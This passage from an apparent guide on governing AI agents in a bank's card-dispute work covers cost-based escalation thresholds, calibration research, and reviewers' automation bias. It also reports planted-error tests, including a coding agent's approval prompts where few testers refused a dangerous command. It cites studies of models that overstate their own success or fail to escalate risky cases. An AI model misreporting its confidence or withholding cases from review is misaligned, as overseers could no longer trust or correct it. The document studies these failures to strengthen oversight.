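A fixed rule sends a case to a person based on a fact that software can check, regardless of the agent's assessment. For example, the amount may be over £200, the customer's record may be marked for staff service, or the action may be irreversible. Fixed rules suit harms that money can't repair. They also suit fraud, because fraudsters write their claims to look ordinary, which makes the agent more confident in those claims. But fixed rules are blunt, so a £200 limit can miss a doubtful £190 claim and still send a person a £210 double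 charge that anyone could settle in a minute.

An uncertainty trigger can catch that £190 claim. The agent, or software that scores its work, estimates the chance that the proposed refund is wrong, and the case goes to a person if that chance is too high. This suits frequent, moderate losses that the bank can price, but it depends on how accurate the estimate is.

An agent should hand over any request outside its scope, however likely it is to get it right. An agent that handles disputes has no authority to arrange an overdraft, even if it has a 99 per cent chance of doing so correctly. The case should go to someone in lending, since a dispute clerk may have no authority over credit either.

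*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes ambiguity, where a model cannot tell which answer is right, from novelty, where a case is unlike the model's training data. It describes a separate filter for novelty that checks each case before it reaches the model. The bank could also filter messages before they reach the agent, sending any outside the three approved kinds of dispute to staff. Its filter would have to compare each request with the scope document, because an overdraft request is out of scope even though it resembles text in any language model's training data.

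### What a review is worth

For the uncertainty trigger, the bank can calculate how much doubt justifies a review. Let p be the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, L the loss if a wrong refund goes out, r the cost of a review and d the catch rate. If the agent acts alone, the bank loses pL on average. If the agent escalates, the bank pays r and still loses p(1 − d)L through the errors the reviewer misses. Escalating is cheaper when:

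r + p(1 − d)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves r < pdL, so the agent should escalate when:

**p > r/(dL)**

At the invented bank, a review costs £4, made up of £2.50 for six minutes of a clerk's time at £25 an hour and £1.50 for the delay to the customer. Suppose wrong refunds cost £160 on average and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them. The threshold for review is then 4/(0.8 × 160), or 3.1 per cent.

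If a parcel claim has a 10 per cent chance of error, acting alone costs £16 on average, while escalating costs £7.20 (£4 for the review and £3.20 for errors the clerk misses), so the agent should escalate. For a double charge with a 1 per cent chance of error, acting alone costs £1.60 and escalating costs £4.32, so the agent should pay without escalating.

The threshold rises as the amount at stake falls. It is 25 per cent for a loss of £20, and for losses under £5 a review costs more than it could save even if the agent were certain to be wrong. L has to include harm to the customer as well as money. Nobody can put a sensible figure on L for a customer whose partner controls her account, so her case belongs under a fixed rule.

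The formula also assumes that reviewers never turn a correct proposal into a wrong decision. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for a junior agent that can pass work to a senior one. If the senior gets a fraction q of cases right, escalating after the junior has finished its work is worthwhile when p > (1 − q) + r/L. If the bank's clerks decided 2 per cent of cases wrongly, the threshold under this version would be 4.5 per cent.

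### From the reject option to learning to defer

This reasoning is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s, analysed the trade-off in 1970 between making errors and refusing to answer, which is now called the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) formally states his rule. If a rejection costs a fraction c of what an error costs, the machine should answer only when its chance of error is below c. With the bank's figures, c is 4/160, or 2.5 per cent. The machine doesn't need the exact probability of error, only whether it is below c.

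Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, however well the person who receives the case decides it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the model also accounts for that person's strengths and weaknesses. They proved that using a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is worse, so it may be better for the model to decide even when its prediction is uncertain. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, later developed a training method with a stronger theoretical basis.

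The same thing can happen with card disputes. Clerks might catch 90 per cent of wrong refunds for double charges, because the ledger shows the payments, but only 30 per cent of false parcel claims. The thresholds would then be 2.8 per cent for double charges and 8.3 per cent for parcel claims. The bank would be unwise to accept the higher threshold and let the agent pay more doubtful parcel claims. It could give clerks the shop's proof of delivery, which would raise their catch rate and make each review more useful.

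### When the queue outgrows the staff

The invented bank sends about 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly disputes to staff. Suppose 2,800 go to staff because of fixed rules or the agent's scope, and the other 1,200, or 12 per cent of all disputes, because of uncertainty. At six minutes each, reviewing those 1,200 takes 120 hours a month, or about four hours a day.

Suppose the clerks can do 45 of these reviews a day, and a new model version raises the number needed from 40 to 60. The backlog grows by 15 a day. After a month, 450 customers are waiting and a new case takes ten days to reach a clerk.

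Clerks under that pressure may approve cases faster. If they caught 40 per cent of errors instead of 80, the expected loss after review on a case with a 10 per cent chance of error would rise from £3.20 to £9.60. The bank's records would show that a person had approved every refund, so the decline would be easy to miss.

The bank could instead raise the threshold openly until the number of cases fits the staff. The agent's owner should approve and record any change to the threshold, because by raising it the bank chooses to accept more wrong refunds. Each review saves pdL − r on average, so clerks should generally take the cases with the largest saving first. For example, a doubtful £190 claim comes before an equally doubtful £20 one. Cases that a fixed rule sends to a person or that fall outside the agent's scope must stay in the queue however long it gets, because the agent has no authority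 to decide them.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of dividing fraud alerts between a model and nine analysts, each with limited time. The method cut the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4 per cent on average. The analysts were simulated, so the result supports planning around capacity but doesn't predict what a real team would save.

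A monthly average can hide a week in which staff have more cases than they can review. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset, sets analysts' capacity for each batch of cases because work that balances over a month may not balance each day. In the example of a large shop's collapse, the agent's daily cap would leave staff with about 2,200 claims in a week. At six minutes each, those claims would take 220 hours, nearly twice the time staff usually spend on uncertain cases in a month.

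### Whether a model's stated confidence can carry the rule

The cost rule requires a value for p, and the easiest way to get one is to prompt the model for its confidence level. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the refunds given 95 per cent confidence, 95 per cent should be right.

The confidence a model states often doesn't match its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. One set asked them to estimate a person's age at death. When the guess had to fall within a year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the real chance of being right was 9.6 per cent. With a margin of 20 years,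 their confidence was 80.5 per cent and the real chance was 92 per cent.

An agent with this pattern would be too confident to hand over the hard disputes that need a person, and would fill the bank's queue with easy ones because it was not confident enough to handle them itself.

Rounding creates another problem. In the same study, 91 per cent of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61 per cent for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The bank requires at least 96.9 per cent confidence, so a model that reports only 95 or 100 would have to report 100 to pay anything.

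These models are now old, and some newer ones do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated a Brier score for each, which is the average squared gap between stated probability and result (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent models, scored worst, so a bank can't assume that an update will improve calibration.

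Work with several steps appears to be harder to judge than single questions. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then asked the same models to review the finished work:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
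| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found a similar tendency in eight models acting as embodied agents, which carry out tasks in an environment. The models made more accurate judgements after a task than before it, but still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

The most recent evidence comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures it had at least an even chance of settling. For the 87 that qualified for the main analysis, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7 per cent on average, but it solved only nine (10.3 per cent). The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks its own problems will tend to pick the ones it overrates. The model's estimates were still useful for ranking the problems,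 since it solved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75 per cent or more and only 5 of the other 70.

If the agent's confidence scores rank cases usefully, the bank can correct the values using its own results. During a trial in which clerks decide without seeing the agent's answer, the bank can group cases by stated confidence and count the agent's errors in each group. If the agent is wrong in 6 per cent of the cases where it states 95 per cent confidence, the bank uses 6 per cent as p.

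About 95 correct answers in a row would give the bank 95 per cent confidence that a group's error rate is below 3.1 per cent. Even if the true error rate were 1 per cent, a run that long would occur only 38 per cent of the time, so the bank should plan for several hundred cases per group. It would also need to repeat the test for each new model version.

Correcting the scores can't help much if they rank cases poorly. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions to fit actual results, which reduced the average calibration error to about 1 percentage point. But successful tasks had received higher scores than failed ones only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the bank's scores were that weak, nearly every case would end up with a similar p, and the agent would escalate almost everything or almost nothing. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal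 Confidence* (2026) describes an extreme case in which small models report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

Chow's rule also performs badly when its probability estimates are significantly wrong, according to earlier work cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). A bank can rely less on the model's stated confidence by adding other evidence. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation system in which a second model estimates whether the first is right, using several signals besides stated confidence. For card disputes, the type of claim and any missing documents may well predict errors better than the agent's confidence.

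### Why software should apply the threshold

Even a model with an accurate estimate of its chance of error may not escalate at the right point. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and gave them a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Each model made its prediction and then chose to act on it or escalate. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so readily that their estimates were above 100 per cent. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

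Explaining the costs helped some models. The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which means it should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 per cent. This raised its share of lower-cost choices only slightly, from 62.0 to 63.9 per cent. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 78.8 per cent, and GPT-5-mini reached 87.1 per cent.

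After training on worked calculations, Qwen chose correctly almost 100 per cent of the time, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time at the same costs. A model can evidently learn the arithmetic, but ordinary software already does it perfectly. The bank should estimate p from its own records and have software compare it with the threshold.

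### A minimum level of escalation

A model can also detect a risk without escalating the case for approval. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested this on account setup for new employees. A contact-centre company supplied 166 synthetic employee profiles that it considered realistic. The company's policy required human approval for the 43 profiles that combined high data access with a management or contractor role. Two small models, Qwen2.5 and llama3.1, had to assign each profile to standard handling, enhanced handling or human approval.

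Qwen2.5 didn't send any of the 43 profiles that needed approval to a person. It chose enhanced handling for all of them, which was one level too low. Its overall accuracy was still 74 per cent because the other 123 profiles didn't need approval. Llama3.1 sent all 43 to a person, along with ten that didn't need approval.

The researchers then added a floor, a minimum level of caution that software calculates from the employee's record. The final decision is the more cautious of the model's choice and the floor. If several rules apply, the strictest sets the floor. If the model returns an unusable answer, the software applies the policy itself. With the floor, all 43 profiles went to a person under both models. Llama3.1 still sent eight others to a person unnecessarily, because the floor can make a decision more cautious but never less.

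The perfect result follows from the design, as the researchers acknowledge. The models' failures without the floor are more informative, but the models never saw the policy. Qwen2.5 therefore judged what deserved approval differently from the company, rather than disobeying an instruction. A larger model that had read the policy might do much better, but a bank would still have to measure how often it made mistakes.

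The invented bank can put its fixed rules into a floor of this kind. A £64 dispute from a customer with the staff-service marker would go to a person however confident the agent was in its answer, and the agent could still escalate other £64 disputes when its confidence was low. The floor depends on accurate records, because the software will treat a customer who should have the marker as an ordinary customer if nobody has added it.

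### Training agents on escalation labels

Developers can also teach the agent when to escalate. In *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, Sarkar (2026) built tasks from the FCA's rulebook and labelled each one according to whether the agent should answer or escalate. Requests for a guarantee or for tax-avoidance structures, for example, were labelled "escalate". A developer can use these labels to score the agent's choices automatically and reward the correct ones in training.

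Sarkar ran the experiment twice with the same code, starting model, test tasks and random seed. Before any extra training, the agent escalated all the cases it should have in the first run, but only half of them in the second. Training it to give better answers appeared to lower that share to 50 per cent in the first run and raise it to 100 per cent in the second. Training a version specifically to escalate, which Sarkar tried only in the second run, made no measurable difference.

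Each run used only eight test tasks, about a quarter of which were meant to need escalation, so a single task could account for the whole swing. The second run also used 20 training examples instead of ten, but this can't explain why the untrained agents differed. Sarkar suspects small differences in hardware and software, and presents the instability as the main finding.

Scoring escalation is still a sound idea, but a bank would need a much larger test. It would have to test each version of the agent on roughly 200 cases that call for escalation to tell a version that escalates 90 per cent of them from one that escalates 80 per cent. It would also need better labels, since Sarkar wrote the original labels from templates without an expert check. Two experienced clerks could label the bank's cases separately. If they disagree on a case, the agent should probably escalate it.

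Sarkar's system also had software meant to force escalation, but it never intervened in either run because it checked for answers that cited no rule, and the model always cited one. The same safeguard had raised correct escalations from none to two-thirds in an earlier test with a much cruder agent, so a safeguard that works with one agent may do nothing with its replacement.

### Too little escalation and too much

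When an agent escalates too many cases, the bank notices quickly because the queue grows and clerks complain. Escalating too few is much harder to detect, since a wrong refund that nobody reviews looks the same as a correct one. Managers are therefore likely to hear far more arguments for escalating fewer cases than for escalating more.

To balance this, the bank should track both the share of cases needing a person that were escalated and the share of escalated cases that needed a person. Llama3.1 without the floor scored 100 per cent on the first and 81 per cent on the second (43 of 53). Qwen2.5 scored zero on the first.

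To get the first figure, the bank has to check a random sample of the refunds the agent makes alone. It could also check extra cases from just below the threshold, where errors should be more common if the estimates are reliable. It still needs the random sample to find mistakes the agent made with high confidence.

### What a good handover contains

The six-minute review assumes that the clerk doesn't have to start the case again. For the £190 parcel claim, the handover might contain:

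| What the clerk needs | What the agent passes on |
|---|---|
| The decision and deadline | Approve or refuse a £190 refund by Thursday at 5 p.m. |
| The reason for the handover | The estimated chance of error is 9 per cent, and the threshold for this amount is 2.6 per cent |
| The original evidence | The customer's message, the card payment and the shop's delivery photograph |
| What conflicts or is missing | The photograph shows a blue door, the customer says hers is green, and nobody signed for the parcel |
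| Work so far | The agent has asked the customer for evidence once, and no money has moved |
| The proposal and the best case against it | Refund in full, although she has made two similar claims since June |
| The choices | Approve, refuse, ask the shop for more proof or pass the case to the fraud team |

The clerk needs the originals because a summary can repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent misread the date on the delivery photograph and wrote that the parcel was late, she couldn't catch the error from the summary alone. The bank might also show her the evidence before the proposal, so that she forms her own view first.

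The programming study by Kaddour and colleagues provides some support for asking for the case against the proposal. Models became less overconfident when they were told to look for faults before estimating success. One reviewer gave a faulty fix an 85 per cent chance of success, while a reviewer told to find problems noticed that the fix was incomplete and gave it 25 per cent.

Pacella and colleagues recommend telling reviewers when a policy rule, rather than the model, determined how the system handled a case. A clerk who sees only "confidence: 99 per cent" beside a vulnerable customer's dispute may approve it at once, without realising that the bank wanted her to check something the agent can't judge. She should see that the staff-service marker caused the handover, though she may not need to know the private reason for it. The case should also go to someone with the right training.

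The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. The refund should wait, and the case should move to a supervisor before the deadline passes. If the clerk refuses the refund, the software should block the agent from resubmitting it with a different explanation. The case can reopen if the customer provides new evidence, but it should go back to a person.

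## Checking that human reviewers catch errors

The dispute agent's escalation rule assumed that reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, a figure invented for the example. Any plan that relies on human approval similarly assumes, often without saying so, that a person who can refuse a proposal will refuse it when it is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Researchers have tested the assumption in medicine, lending and programming, often by giving people deliberately wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

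### Accepting a machine's wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine. A clerk makes an error of commission if she approves a £190 refund because the agent proposed it, even though the delivery photograph shows the parcel on the customer's doorstep. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't look for possible fraud because the agent didn't mention it.

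*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that tested how well radiologists catch wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

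Training people to use AI doesn't ensure that they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without access to AI, so part of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice.

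Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the recommendations in only 55 per cent of cases, but they were no more likely to reject them when the AI was biased. A bank therefore can't infer from a high rejection rate that its reviewers are catching errors.

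### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

Most of those systems were older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis, and finds the same pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, so there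 is much less evidence for the second figure.

The averages conceal cases in which human review clearly helped. One earlier experiment used the same design and the same accuracy of AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People were better than the AI at identifying birds and worse at spotting fake reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Their results across the 106 experiments fit this explanation, since people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

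For the invented bank, this means using its trials to measure how accurately clerks decide each type of dispute without the agent. If clerks get 96 per cent of double charges right and the agent gets 99 per cent, a clerk's approval will probably add little and may do harm. If clerks get 85 per cent of parcel claims right and the agent gets 75 per cent, approval is much more likely to be worth its cost.

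The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but the bank could act on it at little cost by having software match the payments while the clerk judges whether the customer's story is believable.

### How often users approve an agent's actions

Physicians in medical trials consider a handful of cases with care, whereas people who supervise agents may see hundreds of requests. The best data come from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

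Anthropic commissioned a test in which a research vendor replaced one approval request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, and a developer whose own files were at risk might have been more careful. Still, the gap between 13.6 per cent and the 80 per cent in the bank's calculation is too large to dismiss.

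The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. This suggests that people engage more when they judge a whole piece of work. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

People also oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it. The figures can't show whether they interrupt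 at the right moments.

### What lowers the catch rate

Rare errors give a reviewer little reason to check. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, a clerk who approves everything without reading it will be right 99 per cent of the time. Most of the medical trials planted errors in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, so reviewers at a bank, who see far fewer errors, may well check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested part of this idea on an AI reviewer. The AI checked more when researchers told it that errors were more common, but this is not direct evidence about people.

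The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 cases (about 7 per cent). Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among the Claude Code testers suggests that a long run of requests may matter more than a short deadline.

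A persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer much harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, and overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

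The harm occurred mostly when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the AI, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study in which visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased AI advice on clinicians.

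This may explain why the two meta-analyses appear to conflict. The first found that explanations made no significant difference, while the second associated them with better human performance. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will help when the AI is usually right and hurt when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A link to the two identical £64 payments makes the answer easy to check, but a fluent paragraph on why a customer seems honest doesn't.

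Reviewers also need the underlying evidence. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught none of the planted defects in financial briefs when it couldn't look up the original statements. With one lookup it caught 32 per cent, with three 48 per cent, and with nine all of them. But people can miss errors even with a full record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that users overlooked small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped users find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

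Lost skill is the least certain of these causes. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes warnings that trainees who rely on AI may not learn to reason independently, but most of these warnings come from opinion pieces and surveys. The mammography study supports taking them seriously, because the most experienced readers resisted bad advice best. If the dispute agent settles all the easy cases, new clerks may never gain that experience.

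### The dispute example with a catch rate of one half

Suppose the invented bank's clerks catch only half of the errors, while a review still costs £4 and a wrong refund £160. Escalating a case is then worthwhile only if the chance that the refund is wrong exceeds 5 per cent, up from 3.1 per cent, and the bank still pays half of the wrong refunds that reach a clerk.

The table assumes that the bank keeps sending 1,200 uncertain cases to clerks each month and that 10 per cent of the proposals, or 120, are wrong. The last row uses the catch rate from the Claude Code test to show how much the result depends on that rate, and is not a forecast of how bank clerks would perform.

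| Catch rate | Threshold for review | Wrong refunds that pass each month | Monthly loss from them | Cost of escalating a case with a 10% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1% | 24 | £3,840 | £7.20 |
| 50% | 5.0% | 60 | £9,600 | £12.00 |
| 13.6% | 18.4% | 104 | About £16,600 | £17.80 |

Letting the agent act alone on such a case costs £16 on average, so review at the lowest catch rate costs more than no review. At a 50 per cent catch rate, review is still cheaper than letting the agent act alone on this case. If the chance of error is only 4 per cent, review is more expensive, because escalating costs £7.20 and acting alone costs £6.40.

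The bank could raise the threshold to 5 per cent and accept the extra losses, but it should first work out what better reviewing would save. For a case with a 10 per cent chance of error, restoring the catch rate to 80 per cent would save £4.80. At £25 an hour, that would pay for about 11 more minutes of a clerk's time. Hurrying clerks through six-minute reviews may therefore cost the bank more than it saves.

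### Remedies and the evidence for them

A bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting wrong proposals among the real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this, and also tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the agent. The invented bank could copy old disputes, change the details, insert a realistic error and block the refund tool from paying them. If clerks caught 25 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 36 and 64 per cent, well below the 80 per cent the bank had assumed.

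The planted errors must be as subtle as real ones, or the test will overstate how many errors the clerks catch. The bank also needs to count how many sound proposals the clerks refuse, because a clerk who refused everything would catch every planted error. Planting errors is a proven way to measure a catch rate, and several of the studies above depend on it. It is plausible that planting errors also keeps reviewers alert, but those studies didn't test this.

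Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has a mixed record. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to consult an AI either before or after forming their own view. Those who consulted it first scored 85 per cent and those who consulted it second scored 82 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The score without AI was 75 per cent. The clinicians' answers also appeared to sway the AI when it received them, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently.

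The review is probably weakest when the clerk can change her decision after seeing the agent's. For its riskiest refunds, the bank could have the clerk decide from the evidence alone. Software would then compare her decision with the agent's, and a second clerk would settle any disagreement. This costs more, so it suits a sample or the largest claims better than all 1,200 cases.

Warnings tied to the particular case have better evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because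 half of the advice was wrong, the lights had many errors to flag. A bank would also have to watch for false green lights, which might reassure a clerk as the misleading sources reassured Chanda's physicians.

The Claude Code test supports workload limits, though no trial has tested a limit itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk tier. If cases exceed it, the firm would slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add staff. The bank could find its own limit by planting errors early and late in a shift to see when clerks start to catch fewer of them. It could then move clerks to other work before that point. That work could include settling disputes without the agent, which would also preserve their skill.

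The choice of agent also affects how many cases people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent. A bank that compares suppliers on accuracy alone could have to review about a third more cases.

Finally, reviewers need the power to stop the system. A clerk who can only refuse refunds one at a time can do little about an agent that starts making the same mistake in every case. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a loan officer who makes the final decision and can also pause the AI if she detects systematic bias. This is a design argument without experimental evidence. At the invented bank, any clerk might suspend refunds for one type of claim until the team leader has reviewed them, but clerks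 are unlikely to use that power if the bank rates them on approvals per hour.

### Whether fast agents should need human approval at all

UK Finance, which represents about 300 firms, argues in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) that it is unclear how much human oversight regulators expect, or when. It says that requiring a human in the loop can seem "fundamentally at odds" with agents, whose purpose is to decide without human input. It would rather have people oversee outputs and outcomes, and suggests that machines could do some of the oversight. It also asks regulators to discuss the matter with industry before issuing any guidance on agents, which makes it harder for them to provide the clarity it wants.

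The Claude Code test offers some support for machine oversight. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands, most of which people approved. The testers stopped only six that the check allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 per cent. However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and false parcel claims are often less obvious. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

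*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs isn't enough because it can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise the process while it runs. This concern applies to the dispute agent, since a refund can look correct even when the agent has misread a receipt. But a clerk who watched every search the agent made would soon stop paying attention.

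Regulators have partly answered the complaint about clarity. Sheldon Mills's review for the FCA says a firm can't simply state that a human is "in the loop". According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, firms will need to be clear about what the oversight involves, what information reviewers receive and how they record a challenge. Each firm still has to decide which actions need approval.

Others want a person to decide certain cases no matter how accurate the machine is. The research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in lending, especially when a case is ambiguous. Social Europe's *Putting People at the Heart of the AI Revolution in Finance* reports that Spain's collective agreement for bank workers ensures that no algorithm has the final word on a worker's career. Software that caught more errors wouldn't satisfy them, because their concern is who has the right to decide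 and whether the person affected can make her case to someone.

The presence of a person also changes how customers respond. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank in which bankers had the final say over an AI's investment advice. The bankers' changes did not lower the average quality of the advice. Customers followed it more closely than advice from AI alone, mainly because a banker's involvement made them trust it emotionally, not because they thought it was better. The customers gained in this case, but the same trust would have cost them money if the advice had been bad.

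A firm should therefore decide what each approval is for. If a bank has a clerk approve £450 refunds to catch errors, it should keep that step only while tests with planted errors show that it works, and otherwise improve or replace it. If a bank has a loan officer make decisions because applicants deserve a human decision, it should keep her in that role even if she catches few errors. The bank then needs another control to find the errors, and shouldn't let her take the blame for those she had little chance of seeing.

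## Keeping records from which each action can be reconstructed

By the time a customer, a court or the FCA asks about a refund, the clerk on duty may have left and the software company may have replaced the model. The invented bank can then answer only from its records, so they have to show what happened, what information the agent had, whose authority it acted under, which version was running and who could have stopped it.

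Most agents produce plenty of logs, but engineers design those logs for finding faults. Guda and colleagues logged their agents' tool calls in a consumer credit deployment, but nothing linked a call to an applicant's case. An auditor who started from one rejected applicant could not reliably trace the documents and checks behind the result. The team added the case number to every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. A bank can avoid this rework by requiring the case number before anyone builds the tools.

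### What the audit trail has to contain

| Question | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The action the agent requested, the action the software carried out, and the final effect |
| On what information? | The agent's instructions, the customer's message and attachments, and every tool call with its result |
| Under whose authority? | The agent's credential, the scope it acted under, each rule check, and any approval or override |
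| With which version? | The versions of the agent, model, prompt, tools and rules |
| Who could have stopped it? | The person on duty, how long she had, and any pause or handover |

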